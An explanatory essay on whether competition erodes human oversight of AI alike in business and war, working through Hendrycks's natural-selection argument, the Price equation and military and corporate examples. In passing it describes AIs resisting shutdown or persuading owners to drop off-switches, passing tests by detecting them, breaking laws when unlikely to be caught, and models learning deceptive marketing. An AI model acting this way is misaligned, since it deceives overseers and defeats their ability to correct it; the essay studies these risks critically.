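# Does competition erode human oversight of AI in the same way in business and in war?

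## What is a competitive selection argument?

A competitive selection argument is the claim that rivalry spreads whichever artificial intelligence (AI) systems and practices win, whether or not anyone wants the result. In debates about AI risk, people use it to explain how human oversight, the ability to check, correct or stop what an AI system does, could disappear without anyone deciding that it should. Oversight takes time and money. If a company or an army can beat its rivals by doing without it, the systems and practices that spread may be the ones with the least oversight. The extreme case is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that shape important outcomes.

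In a competitive selection argument, human oversight could disappear even if every developer is competent and well-meaning, whereas the more familiar worry is that one developer will make one bad mistake.

Suppose two banks each use an AI system to decide loan applications and pay staff to review the decisions before they take effect. The managers of both banks would rather have every bank review decisions than have none do so. But a bank that dropped review could answer applicants the same day and charge them less, and each bank's managers worry that the other bank is about to drop it. The scores below are only illustrative. Higher is better, and Bank A's score comes first.

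| | Bank B keeps review | Bank B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **Bank A keeps review** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Bank A drops review** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps its review, A gets 3 by keeping its own and 4 by dropping it. If B drops its review, A gets 1 by keeping its own and 2 by dropping it. So A does better to drop review whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both drop it and get 2 each, when they would have got 3 each by keeping it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and they call the outcome a Nash equilibrium because neither side can do better by changing course alone. It is the smallest case of a collective action problem, in which everyone in a group would gain if all held back, but each has a reason not to.

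Fear of the other bank is enough to produce this result, but with these scores A drops its review even when it is certain that B will keep reviewing. If dropping review alone were worth 2.5 instead of 4, perhaps because borrowers distrust a bank that lets a machine decide unchecked, A would keep its review as long as it trusted B to do the same. Only fear of being left with a score of 1 would lead A to drop it. A believable promise would solve that milder problem, but in the original one somebody has to enforce the promise.

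The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, worked through a version with a thousand players. A thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so if they all pollute, none of them makes any money. A filter costs $300 a month to run, so if everyone runs one, everyone earns $700. If k farms switch their filters off, a farm without a filter earns 1,000 − k dollars and a farm with one earns 700 − k. The next farmer to disconnect always gains $299, which is the $300 saved minus $1 for that farm's own pollution, while the other 999 farms lose $1 each. Once 400 farms have disconnected, each of those 400 earns $600, less than when everyone filtered, but any one of them would lose another $299 by reconnecting. In Alexander's story, every farmer but one then signs a pact to filter.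 The holdout earns $999 a month while the others earn $699, and slowly the others begin to disconnect again.

Human review of AI resembles the filter to the extent that most of the benefit goes to others rather than to the organisation paying for it. But a reviewer who catches errors that would have driven customers away is worth the salary, and in that case competition would reward the bank that kept reviewing. The scores in the table are based on the opposite assumption, and we need evidence to tell whether they fit real companies and armed forces.

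### Cutting oversight and being replaced

Everyone in these examples makes a strategic choice, meaning that they change course on purpose. A manager, for example, looks at a rival, works out the consequences and cuts the review.

Competition can also change typical practice in an industry when no company changes its own. Suppose companies that will always review their AI's decisions do half of an industry's business, and companies that never will do the other half. If the reviewers grow by 5 per cent a year and the others by 10, the reviewers' share falls to about 28 per cent after twenty years and about 9 per cent after fifty. This change in typical practice through a change in the mix of companies is called selection. The faster the environment changes the mix, the stronger the selection pressure.

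After those fifty years, the careful companies are also more than eleven times their original size, so it sounds odd to say that they lost. *The Future of Human Evolution*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), distinguishes two meanings of "outcompeted". One kind of agent may take over another's resources until the other dies out. Or the losers may survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the population and of its wealth keeps falling. A falling share could be bad enough for oversight, because well-supervised AI systems can prosper and still do little about the growing share of systems outside their group.

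Writers on this subject often conflate strategic choice with selection. Once one competitor gains by giving up some shared value, Alexander wrote, the rest must give it up too "or be outcompeted and replaced by the less scrupulous". Giving up the value is a strategic choice, while being replaced is selection. Strategic choice requires decision-makers who can see their rivals and respond. They can do this within a week, even if neither rival ever disappears. Selection requires lasting differences between competitors and enough growth and failure for those differences to matter, so it cannot operate between two large rivals that do not grow, shrink or disappear. Evidence for one is also poor evidence for the other. If a company relaxes a safety rule and blames a competitor, that supports a claim about strategic choice but does not show that the companies that kept the rule are failing.

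There is a real connection, though, and Bostrom supplied it. Powers that foresee losing if they hold on to some costly practice may cut back on it early, before any rival has overrun them. What selection would have taken a long time to do then happens at once. I would put weight on an awkward consequence of this

Managers or generals who wrongly believe that careful organisations lose will give up oversight just as fast as if they were right.

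Selection can act on AI systems as well as on the organisations that use them. Batu El and James Zou tuned language models to win over simulated audiences, in work that the linguistics blog Language Log discussed in its October 2025 post *Moloch's bargain*. In the sales setting, a 6.3 per cent rise in sales came with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. Nobody had to choose deception, because the tuning favoured whatever won over the audience, and some of that was deceptive. Simulated buyers may be easier to fool than real ones. The experiment covered only sales, elections and social media, so it has no direct bearing on armed forces.

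### From Butler to Hendrycks

The idea is nearly as old as Darwin's theory. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to *The Press* in Christchurch, New Zealand, Samuel Butler (1863) suggested that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for plants and animals. People keep the useful machines, improve them and give them more power to regulate themselves, until humans are to machines as dogs and horses are to humans. Butler called for war on the machines and the immediate destruction of every one, and added that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun. The letter does not describe competition between people, firms or armies.

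Butler added rivalry in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), where he imagined machines that cannot struggle among themselves and so have "got man to do their struggling for them". Anyone who fails to promote the better machines and scrap the worse "is left behind in the race of competition". This is recognisably a competitive selection argument, though the competitors are people in general. Butler mentions profit but does not discuss companies or armies separately.

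Bostrom's paper concerns the far future of human evolution. In one scenario, people copy their minds into software, and the copies hire specialised modules to do their arithmetic, talking and eventually deciding. Those who prefer to do these things themselves lose ground to more efficient rivals. The result could be a rich and complex economy with nobody conscious in it. Many people might want to prevent that, but each would see that their own contribution made no difference and would spend the money on something else. Bostrom concluded that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control the process.

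The rivalry in that paper is mostly economic. Bostrom discussed war only briefly and doubted that it would eliminate the less efficient kind of agent. Fighters can form alliances, so some of the less efficient might end up on the winning side with their safety guaranteed, provided that no doomsday weapon had killed everyone first. So an early version of the argument already included a reason to think that war might select differently than trade does, and perhaps less harshly.

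Alexander's essay covers both firms and countries, but it describes selection only among the firms. Its title comes from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, where Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, stands for whatever keeps a system going when everyone in it hates it. The entry *Moloch* on the wiki of LessWrong, a discussion forum, lists capitalism and arms races among the essay's examples. Alexander wrote that companies that customers don't want go bankrupt and die out, "along with their company DNA". Large countries, in Alexander's account, spend between 5 and 30 per cent of their budgets on defence, which in peacetime only drains money. They are closer to the two banks in the table, because all of them pay and none of them has to disappear.

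The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) also wrote about both in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, focusing on AI. He was interested in processes that continue no matter who carries out which step, just as a group walking to a restaurant will still get there if one member briefly wanders off. In his "Production Web" story, companies adopt software that automates management, and those that don't fall behind. Countries with strict rules loosen them or lose significance, and by the time people see that the companies are working against human survival, it is too late to stop them.

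The military story is the "Flash War", a conflict that automated systems escalate faster than people can intervene. Two countries each build a system to detect attacks and threaten annihilation in return, and one system malfunctions. Critch told this story twice, once with automatic retaliation and once with people watching the screens under orders to retaliate, and everyone dies in both versions. Critch treated wars and economies as two categories of the same kind of process, but pressure to produce drives the economic story, while in the military one countries try to deter threats with threats. No country in the Flash War outgrows a more careful rival. Having people involved doesn't save anyone, because they have false information from the machine and orders that leave them no choice.

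Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety gave the argument its best-known form in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argued that AI development meets the three conditions under which natural selection operates, and named "corporations and militaries" as the source of the competitive pressure. In the paper's central scenario, which he labelled hypothetical, people check an AI's work carefully at first, then stop "in the name of efficiency" after months or years without needing to correct it. Companies and countries that resist the trend lose out to those that go along with it. The paper describes both strategic choice and selection, and applies both to businesses and states.

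### One pressure, two readings

Naming corporations and militaries together leaves open how similar they are supposed to be. Competition may affect both in the same way. If so, a bank that fears losing borrowers and an army that fears losing a battle are under the same pressure, and oversight should weaken in both by much the same steps. Evidence from markets would then be a fair guide to what will happen among armed forces.

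Or perhaps the same pressure erodes oversight in both business and war but is strongest in war, because a losing company can go bankrupt while a losing state can be conquered. Military racing would then be the most dangerous case. We would expect oversight to erode sooner and further there than in business, and evidence from markets would lead us to underestimate the danger.

Both readings assume that the same process erodes oversight in business and in war. If companies lost oversight mainly because careful firms shrink, and armed forces lost it mainly because commanders fear what the other side will do, both readings would be in doubt.

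## How does "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" get from competition to lost oversight?

Butler, Bostrom, Alexander and Critch made their case mostly through stories and examples. Hendrycks wanted a general reason to expect such stories to come true, and thought that evolutionary theory supplied one. He spread the reasoning over many short sections, but it comes down to five premises and two conclusions:

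1. Natural selection occurs wherever individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others.
2. AI systems will meet all three conditions.
3. Competition among companies and among states will be strong enough to overwhelm many of the safety measures that people try to impose.
4. Natural selection usually favours selfish variants, and the exceptions among animals and people would not extend to the way AI systems treat humans.
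5. So the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish (from 1 to 4).
6. AI systems will become more capable than people, and people cannot reliably control selfish systems that are more capable than they are.
7. So competition will probably cost people their oversight of AI, and perhaps control of their own future (from 5 and 6).

Premises 1 and 2 establish only that some kind of selection takes place. The argument depends mostly on premises 3 and 4, and Hendrycks hedged the third, writing that natural selection "may be a dominant force in AI development".

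In this argument, an AI system is selfish if it tends to spread its own design at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. In the same sense, a lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish because its own genes spread at the others' expense. Hendrycks counted an AI that puts a person out of work by doing their job. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, adds AIs that help people develop more intelligent but less interpretable AIs. The definition would also cover the power loom, which put weavers out of work. A definition this broad makes premise 4 easy to accept but premise 6 harder, because a selfish system could be as easy to switch off as a loom. The argument works only if selection favours a narrower kind of selfishness, the kind that gets in the way of correction.

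### The three conditions

The conditions in premise 1 come from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin, who wrote in *The Units of Selection* (1970) that the "logical skeleton" of Darwin's argument could predict change at every level of biological organisation. Hendrycks applied the argument outside biology, using web browsers as one example. Microsoft's Internet Explorer once dominated the market, but it became slow and insecure, and people moved to Google's Chrome. Microsoft then built Internet Explorer's replacement, Edge, on the same underlying technology as Chrome, so Chrome's design spread even into a rival's product, although browsers have no offspring.

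The first condition is **variation**. Hendrycks expected many AI systems rather than a single all-powerful one, because gradual progress leaves time for many to spread and users want different things. An army wants systems that defend it, while a company wants systems that make money.

**Retention**, the second condition, means that each version resembles the one before. Developers often build a new AI by modifying an old one. Even when they train one from scratch, they reuse designs, data and training environments that worked before. AI systems could also imitate one another. Hendrycks thinks the condition holds even when progress is rapid, as long as successive versions are similar.

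The third is **differential fitness**, where fitness is the rate at which people or other AI systems copy, adopt or imitate a design. Useful systems spread, but systems that only seem useful, or that their owners find hard to switch off, might spread too.

It is hard to deny that AI meets these conditions when we state them so loosely. Car designs, musical genres and political parties meet them too, and all three appear in a table of examples in Hendrycks's paper. He didn't think they all threaten humanity. Many are not agents, and many could not exist without people.

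A population can also meet the loose conditions without changing. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007) collected cases in which a trait varies, parents pass it on, and it affects the number of offspring, yet the population stays the same. In one case, taken from the philosopher Robert Brandon, richer individuals have more offspring and wealth runs in families, but offspring also tend to be poorer than their parents, and the two tendencies cancel exactly. In another, individuals of middling height have the most offspring, but some of those offspring turn out tall or short, which restores the original mix.

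Godfrey-Smith therefore proposed stricter conditions. The trait must help cause the difference in offspring, and inheritance must have no "directional bias". Hendrycks adopted nearly the same wording in an appendix. But AI developers introduce such a bias all the time. A company can copy a rival's successful design and retrain it to ask for permission more often. Selection would still be at work, but oversight might stay level or increase. Hendrycks concluded that evolution by natural selection "is assured given basic conditions", which is true only of the strict conditions, and AI development may not meet those. It does meet the looser conditions, but they don't guarantee evolution by natural selection.

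### Working through the Price equation

Hendrycks based his case for applying Darwin outside biology partly on an equation that George Price published in 1970. One way to write it is:

change in mean z = Cov(w, z) / mean w + E(w × change in z) / mean w

Here z is any measurable trait, and w is fitness. Cov(w, z), the covariance, is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more copies, and negative if they tend to leave fewer. E is an average over the original population. The first term measures selection, and the second measures transmission, meaning any difference between the copies and their originals.

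To apply this to oversight, let z be the share of an AI system's decisions that a person reviews. Suppose three designs are equally common and buyers reward either speed or careful review. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from Hendrycks.

| Design | Share of decisions reviewed (z) | Copies if buyers reward speed (w) | Copies if buyers reward review (w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1 | 3 |
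| B | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0.1 | 3 | 1 |

At the start, the mean of z is 0.533 and the mean of w is 2. If buyers reward speed, the mean of w × z is (1.0 + 1.0 + 0.3) / 3, or 0.767. The covariance is that figure minus the product of the two means, which is 0.767 − 1.067, or −0.30. Dividing by the mean of w gives −0.15. If every copy is identical to its original, the second term is zero, and the average share of decisions that people review falls from 0.53 to 0.38. If buyers reward review, the covariance is +0.30 and the average rises to 0.68.

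Selection is equally strong in both cases, raising average fitness from 2 to 2.33, but it increases oversight in one and reduces it in the other.

The second term, transmission, can matter as much as the first. Suppose buyers reward speed, but a new law makes everyone who buys design C review 40 per cent of its decisions instead of 10. The transmission term is then +0.15, which cancels the effect of selection, so the average stays at 0.53.

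As the biologist Andy Gardner (2020) explained in *Price's equation made clear*, the equation is an identity that follows from the definitions of its terms, not a prediction. Critics have compared it to the footballer's joke that the way to win is to score more goals than the other team. Gardner replied that this is just what someone learning the game needs to know. But we can't use the equation to predict who will win, or to work out the following generation without new information, a limitation that *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* discusses as "dynamical insufficiency". For example, if designs A, B and C went on making 1, 2 and 3 copies each, the average share reviewed would fall again, to 0.28. But buyers who had just dealt with a lot of unreviewed mistakes might lose interest in design C.

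The equation implies that oversight will change if it is correlated with fitness and nothing offsets the effect. Whether it increases or decreases depends on what the people who choose AI systems reward.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows the same thing with real language models. The experiment used populations of twenty AI agents that answered arithmetic problems for money. All of them ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the written instructions a model receives before it sees a question. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer. One market fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer. The other had no fine but charged them one unit for every token, or small piece of text, they produced. The experimenters replaced bankrupt agents with new ones whose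 prompts were altered copies of successful agents' prompts.

After 25 rounds, accuracy had risen from 37 to 94 per cent in the first market and fallen from 37 to 10 per cent in the second, where the average length of an answer had also roughly halved. The two markets were about equally harsh to begin with, since under their rules an average agent would have lost about 215 units a round in the first and 209 in the second.

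Accuracy collapsed in the second market because agents that wrote less also reasoned less, not because anyone paid for wrong answers. The agents did not plan this, since none of them knew the rules or received any feedback. Human review could disappear in a similar way if buyers paid for speed without considering review. In a third population, where agents were removed at random instead of by a market, accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent. That rise was not statistically significant, but it may mean that rewriting the prompts tended to improve them, which would make it an effect of transmission and not selection.

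The market was very artificial. The experimenters built in the three conditions, and few real customers would keep paying for sums that are wrong nine times out of ten. So the experiment supports the claim that selection can act on AI systems without anyone intending it, but it gives no reason to expect real buyers to reward less oversight.

### From routine checks to an AI that nobody can switch off

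Hendrycks uses the paper's central scenario, which is mostly about companies, to explain why he expects less oversight to be a competitive advantage. At the start of the scenario, people stop checking the AI's work after it has gone a long time without errors.

An AI can have a long run without errors and still make many mistakes later. If it makes 3 mistakes per 1,000 decisions, a reviewer who checks 1,000 decisions has about a 5 per cent chance of finding none. A company that then let it make a million decisions unchecked could expect 3,000 mistakes. Dropping review might still be reasonable if the mistakes do little harm. But dropping it because of an error-free run depends on having a long record of routine use. Advertising software can build up such a record within months, whereas a system designed for a major war may have none.

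Next, people give the AI broader goals. In Hendrycks's example, a company has spent a year giving its AI detailed descriptions of the advertisements it wants, with good results. The company then finds that it can save effort by asking for a new campaign based on past successes. To carry out such tasks, the AI may need to spend the company's money, direct other AIs, and hire or fire staff. Reviewers would then have to judge whole plans instead of individual advertisements.

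Users also give their AIs side-constraints, which are limits on how an AI may pursue its goal. A responsible company might tell its AI "never break the law", and a less responsible one might say "don't get caught". Hendrycks expected the second AI to do better because it can do everything the first can and has extra options.

Suppose that an AI gets ten chances a year to make $100,000 by breaking the law, with a 5 per cent chance each time of a $1 million fine. Each offence earns $50,000 on average, so an AI that breaks the law whenever it expects to profit earns its owner $500,000 a year more than one that always obeys. If the chance of a fine rises to 20 per cent, each offence loses $100,000 on average, so the first AI obeys the law too and both earn the same. On these assumptions, the less scrupulous AI sometimes earns more on average than the scrupulous one, and never earns less.

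But the assumptions leave out the AI's mistakes and other people's reactions. An AI that still estimated the risk at 5 per cent after it had risen to 20 would cost its owner a million dollars a year. Customers or regulators may also treat a company differently once they know what its AI is prepared to do. The extra options are an advantage only if the AI judges the risks well and customers and regulators don't object to them.

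For the last step, Hendrycks imagined two AIs, one easy to deactivate and the other so tightly integrated into daily operations that removing it would be a nuisance. Over time, people will switch off more of the first kind, so the AIs that remain will tend to be hard to remove, even if no AI ever tried to protect itself. More capable systems might also try to protect themselves, for instance by persuading their owners that an off-switch makes them less reliable. If AIs then design their own successors, people lose influence over the next generation as well.

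Much of this could happen without competition. A monopoly would also like to save money on reviewers and put up with an AI that was a nuisance to remove. But competition makes these changes harder to resist. A monopoly can afford to keep its reviewers if its managers are worried, while a company with cheaper rivals may feel that it can't. Hendrycks writes that companies and countries that resist are "simply outcompeted", but does not estimate how much they would lose by resisting.

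### From Deep Blue to language models

Hendrycks also argued that competition had already been eroding safety for decades. He started with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It searched over 200 million moves a second, using explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, a deep-learning system of the 2010s, was given only the rules of the game and learned by playing. It became much stronger and could learn other games too, but nobody could tell from its program why it chose a move. Large language models learned from the internet and picked up abilities that their developers had not planned. Within days of the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, users had got it to explain how to build a bomb. At each step, Hendrycks wrote, "humans have had less and less oversight".

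Later developments support part of this argument. People do less and less of the work of building AI. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris wrote that AIs already play a "substantial and increasing role" in designing the next generation. Language models are also still far harder to inspect than Deep Blue was.

The story is less convincing now, though, as an account of a steady decline in safety. After a language model learns without supervision, developers train it further on human judgements of its answers, as Hendrycks mentioned elsewhere in the paper. Anyone can tell a language model in plain English what not to do, which was impossible with AlphaZero. Many models also write out their reasoning, and Pilgrim and colleagues kept full transcripts of it for every agent in their experiment. These are means of oversight that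 chess programs didn't have, but they don't guarantee safety. A model may ignore an instruction, and its written reasoning may not show what produced the answer.

Besides, Deep Blue was safe mainly because it could only play chess. A perfectly transparent program in charge of a power grid could be far more dangerous. More capable methods did replace more transparent ones, but a single laboratory with no rivals would have had good reason to make the same switch. This history is therefore weak evidence for premise 3, which is about competition.

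### Why cooperation would not protect people

Natural selection has also produced a lot of cooperation. Vampire bats feed hungry members of their group, and worker ants give up reproducing altogether. Perhaps selection could also produce AI systems that help people, but Hendrycks argued that none of the main explanations for such behaviour would make AI systems treat humans well.

**Reciprocity** is helping someone who may return the favour, or helping in order to earn a good reputation. It works only while each side has something to offer. Hendrycks pointed out that people cooperate with one another but rarely with ravens, because ravens can do little for us. Once AI systems are much more capable than people, they may gain more from cooperating with each other than with us. The argument is consistent with a period, possibly a long one, in which AI systems still depend on people for electricity,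 equipment and permission to operate.

**Kin selection** favours helping relatives because they are likely to carry the same genes. Selection usually favours helping if relatedness times the benefit to the relative exceeds what the helper loses. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so selection favours a sacrifice if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses. With a relatedness of zero, no benefit is large enough. Hendrycks stated the inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion follows from the correct version. He wrote that we are more closely related to cows than to AI systems, and that we would not want AI systems to treat us the way we treat cows. Language models share a great deal of information with us because they learn from human writing, but that would help only if looking after people also spread the AI's own design, which shared vocabulary does not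 ensure.

**Group selection** is the idea that groups of cooperators beat other groups. Darwin thought that a tribe whose members would sacrifice themselves for the common good would defeat most others. This would protect people only if mixed groups of humans and AIs outperformed groups made up only of AIs, and Hendrycks expected humans to become a burden eventually. He also argued that group selection encourages kindness within a group and viciousness towards outsiders, as among chimpanzees. If AIs came to treat one another as the group, humans would be the outsiders. The argument from group selection is less independent of the one from kin selection than it seems, because the two are mathematically equivalent descriptions of the same process, as Gardner explained.

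Hendrycks also considered the hope that more intelligent AIs would be more moral. This would keep people safe only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AIs act on them. If each condition had an independent 80 per cent chance of holding, the chance of all three holding would be about 51 per cent.

These replies are strongest for a distant future in which people have nothing to offer, and weaker for the period in which people would be losing oversight, because people still pay for AI systems then and decide which ones to run.

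### Who is doing the selecting?

Hendrycks argues in an appendix that people under competition have much less choice than they appear to. He is answering the objection that if people decide which systems to run, the process looks like artificial selection, as in breeding, and people should be able to select for the traits they want. But under competition, a manager may think one system is safer and still buy another to keep up with rivals, in which case competition has determined the result even though a person signed the contract. On this view, "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection".

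In support, he cited Godfrey-Smith as writing that artificial selection is not of theoretical importance within biology. Godfrey-Smith actually dismissed the dichotomy between natural and artificial selection, while explaining why a general definition of evolution need not separate the two. That is reasonable in biology, but for oversight it matters a good deal whether someone can change the selection criteria.

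Natural selection among AIs also doesn't necessarily make them selfish. A manager under pressure from rivals buys whatever wins customers, and customers may want an AI that obeys them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that people select AI for usefulness and so end up with systems that are submissive and flattering rather than selfish. Hendrycks also predicted flattery, but he listed it among the traits that help an AI to spread. By his definition, a flattering AI that spreads at its users' expense is selfish.

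His other replies don't depend on the label. People can select only against behaviour they notice. Volkswagen fitted its cars with software that changed how the engine ran during emissions tests, so the tests favoured cars that were good at passing them. An AI that could tell when people were testing it might pass in the same way. People may also act too late, after they have come to depend on a system. And even if one developer breeds unselfish AIs, another can still build selfish ones that outcompete them.

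Harris put the point about noticing into a mathematical model in which AIs design their successors and people decide how much computing power each one gets. Fitness need not rise, because a series of AIs could each design a worse successor. Harris then assumed that fitness has an upper limit and that every AI has at least some fixed chance of producing a successor that goes on copying itself unchanged. With these assumptions, fitness approaches the highest level that the AIs can reach. If deceiving human evaluators adds to fitness on top of real ability, selection favours both ability and deception. People in this model still end up selecting for deception, even though they have complete control over copying and no companies or armies compete.

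Harris suggested allocating computing power by performance on well-defined tasks instead of by human judgement. This could protect oversight because an objective test is harder to sway than a person. The model leaves out AIs that communicate with one another or adjust their designs to how people behave, so it may well understate the difficulty.

Hendrycks's reply about artificial selection also makes corporations and militaries seem more alike. A general who buys a less supervised system out of fear of an enemy is making a strategic choice, while careful companies losing market share is selection in the ordinary sense. If every choice under pressure counts as natural selection, both are examples of one process, but that similarity comes from the definition and is not evidence that oversight erodes in the same way in business and war.

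### How strong is the pressure?

Hendrycks argued that natural selection is bound to act on AI, which he wrote "leaves only a question of evolutionary pressure's intensity". He conceded that he had not answered that question, but thought the pressure would be high if AI systems adapted quickly, if there were many different kinds, or if economic or international competition were intense. He called high pressure only "plausible".

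This is a large concession. In the earlier example of an evenly split industry, careful companies grew by 5 per cent a year and their rivals by 10, which left the careful companies with about 9 per cent of the business after fifty years. If the rivals had grown by 5.1 per cent, the careful companies would still have about 49 per cent. Selection acts in both cases, but in the second even a modest regulation or a few customers who prefer careful firms could outweigh it.

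The word "only" is also too strong. Intensity would be the only open question if we already knew that the pressure worked against oversight, but in the example with three designs, equally strong selection increased review in one case and reduced it in the other.

Of the three sources of pressure, speed has the best support. Evolution depends on the number of generations, and Hendrycks thought that millions or billions of AI generations could fit into a human lifetime. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares ordinary natural selection with two faster processes. In one, individuals pass on improvements acquired during their lifetimes. In the other, AI agents also generate and choose new variants themselves. When learning is effective enough, each addition makes adaptation faster. But the faster processes may just bring AI systems more quickly to whatever behaviour their objectives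 favour, even if those objectives are mistaken. Speed would make bad rewards more dangerous and leave people less time to notice and correct them.

Competition is harder to assess because Hendrycks listed economic and international rivalry as alternative sources of pressure but measured neither. Lewontin's conditions don't show whether a state's fear of defeat creates more pressure than a company's fear of bankruptcy. For that comparison, Hendrycks relied on an imagined calculation about losing a war.

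## Do these arguments treat business and war alike, or war as the worst case?

Hendrycks's work supports both readings. He described a single competitive process that acts on companies and states alike, and illustrated it mostly with companies. But he used a war to show why sensible people might knowingly risk human extinction.

The longest comparison is in "AI Race", a chapter of *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which Hendrycks wrote with Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside. They sorted the dangers of AI by cause: deliberate misuse, accidents in organisations, AI systems pursuing goals of their own, and competition that pushes people into using unsafe AI even though nobody gains from it. The last category includes both companies and states. Hendrycks and his colleagues thought that failing to stop AI races "would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe", one from which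 humanity could never recover. They did not say whether the corporate race or the military race was worse.

### How military rivalry pushes people aside

The military half of the chapter begins with lethal autonomous weapons, which can find and kill people without human intervention. In 2020 an AI system beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. In March of that year a drone in Libya probably hunted down retreating forces with nobody supervising it.

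Besides skill, autonomous drones appeal to armies because they don't need an operator or a radio link, as remote-controlled drones do, and an enemy can jam a radio link. In war, then, the connection between a weapon and the person supervising it is a target, which gives armies a reason to do without it that companies mostly lack. A bank's rivals may offer cheaper loans, but they can't lawfully block the connection between its loan software and the staff who review the loans.

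Some of the dangers in this half of the chapter have little to do with oversight. A government that can attack without risking its own soldiers may face less opposition at home, and so go to war more readily. AI could also make cyberattacks more damaging and harder to trace, so a state might retaliate against the wrong country. Russian military hackers had already cut power to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine for several hours in 2015. These are good reasons to worry about military AI, but they would apply even if a person approved every attack.

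The pace of war matters more for oversight. Commanders already receive more information than their staff can absorb, so they use AI to make sense of it. That lets them act faster, which gives the enemy less time to respond and a reason to automate too. Suppose officers need ten minutes to check a warning of an attack and have thirty before the missiles land. If new weapons cut those thirty minutes to eight, the officers can't finish the check, however much they value it.

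Automatic retaliation is the extreme case. A 2014 leak revealed that the US National Security Agency was developing MonsterMind, a system to detect and block cyberattacks without human involvement, and there were suggestions that it might one day retaliate on its own. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* discusses this alongside the case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when the early-warning system indicated that American nuclear missiles were approaching. Petrov judged it a false alarm and did not pass it on, and the cause turned out to be a technical fault.

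Petrov's story is a strong argument for keeping people involved, but an officer who followed Soviet protocol would have reported the warning as real. Critch made a similar point with the version of the "Flash War" in which people watch the screens under orders to retaliate. A person in the chain of command helps only if they have the time, information and freedom to disagree with the machine. People can also be the danger. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the captain and political officer of a Soviet submarine agreed to launch a nuclear torpedo, and only the presence of the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, prevented it.

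Hendrycks and his colleagues cite the Flash Crash of 2010 as evidence that automated systems can escalate a mistake too quickly for anyone to intervene. Trading algorithms reacted to one another and wiped out about a trillion dollars of share value within minutes. In a flash war, automated weapons would escalate in the same way. The comparison suggests that fast automated rivals behave alike in markets and in war. It also supports treating war as the worst case, because share prices soon recovered after the Flash Crash, while deaths in a flash war would be irreversible.

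Automation might also make it harder to punish commanders who break the laws of war. An army may be able to attack more effectively if it takes no care to spare civilians. Fear of prosecution helps restrain commanders, but they have less to fear if they can blame a faulty system. The business parallel is the company whose AI may break the law as long as it isn't caught.

### How corporate rivalry does it

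The corporate half opens with Microsoft's launch of an AI-powered search engine in February 2023. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said, "A race starts today." Within weeks, the search engine's chatbot had threatened users. Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, had written in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry then about things that could be fixed later.

Microsoft launched the chatbot hastily but could still change or withdraw it, so it kept oversight in the sense of being able to correct the system. Schillace's advice is reasonable for faults that a company can fix later, but dangerous if people apply it to systems they might not be able to switch off.

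Three older disasters carry most of the weight in this half:

- Ford, under pressure from imported cars, developed the Pinto in only 25 months. Its fuel tank could explode in a rear collision, and people died in the fires.
- Boeing, competing with Airbus, rushed out the 737 MAX with new flight-control software, too little testing and too little pilot training. Two crashes killed 346 people.
- Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary neglected maintenance and training at its pesticide plant in Bhopal as profits fell. In 1984 a gas leak there killed thousands of people and injured up to half a million.

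In each case a company saved time or money and other people suffered for it, which fits the argument well. But we can't tell whether competition makes disasters more common from three disasters chosen because competition seemed to play a part. The next chapter of the same work, on accidents within organisations, opens with disasters that Hendrycks and his colleagues attribute to other causes: the explosion of the Challenger space shuttle, the nuclear accident at Chernobyl, and a leak of anthrax from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk that killed at least 66 people. To measure the effect of competition, we would need to compare accident rates among similar organisations with and without rivals.

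Aviation also has a better record than the Boeing crashes suggest. Hendrycks reported in his earlier paper that deaths in US commercial aviation had fallen by 95 per cent in twenty years, and he credited regulation. Airlines and aircraft makers competed throughout that time. The industry's record therefore shows that rivalry usually doesn't defeat a strong safety system, although Boeing's case shows that it can.

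Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside wrote that the Sverdlovsk laboratory faced no significant competitive pressure, since the state ran it. Yet it was a military laboratory during the Cold War, which they describe, when discussing military competition, as an intense rivalry that pushed both sides to build ever more dangerous weapons. If the Sverdlovsk accident wasn't a product of competition, it is hard to see why a military AI accident would be. If it was, it is the closest military equivalent to Bhopal in their work, because it was an actual disaster rather than a near miss.

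In the rest of the corporate half, Hendrycks and his colleagues predicted that companies that replace staff with AI will undercut those that don't, just as power looms undercut hand weaving. AI may also take over AI research. They imagined 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working a hundred times faster than a person, together doing the work of a million researchers. People might then hand over one task after another until they no longer knew how to run their own civilisation and could not take the tasks back, which they called enfeeblement.

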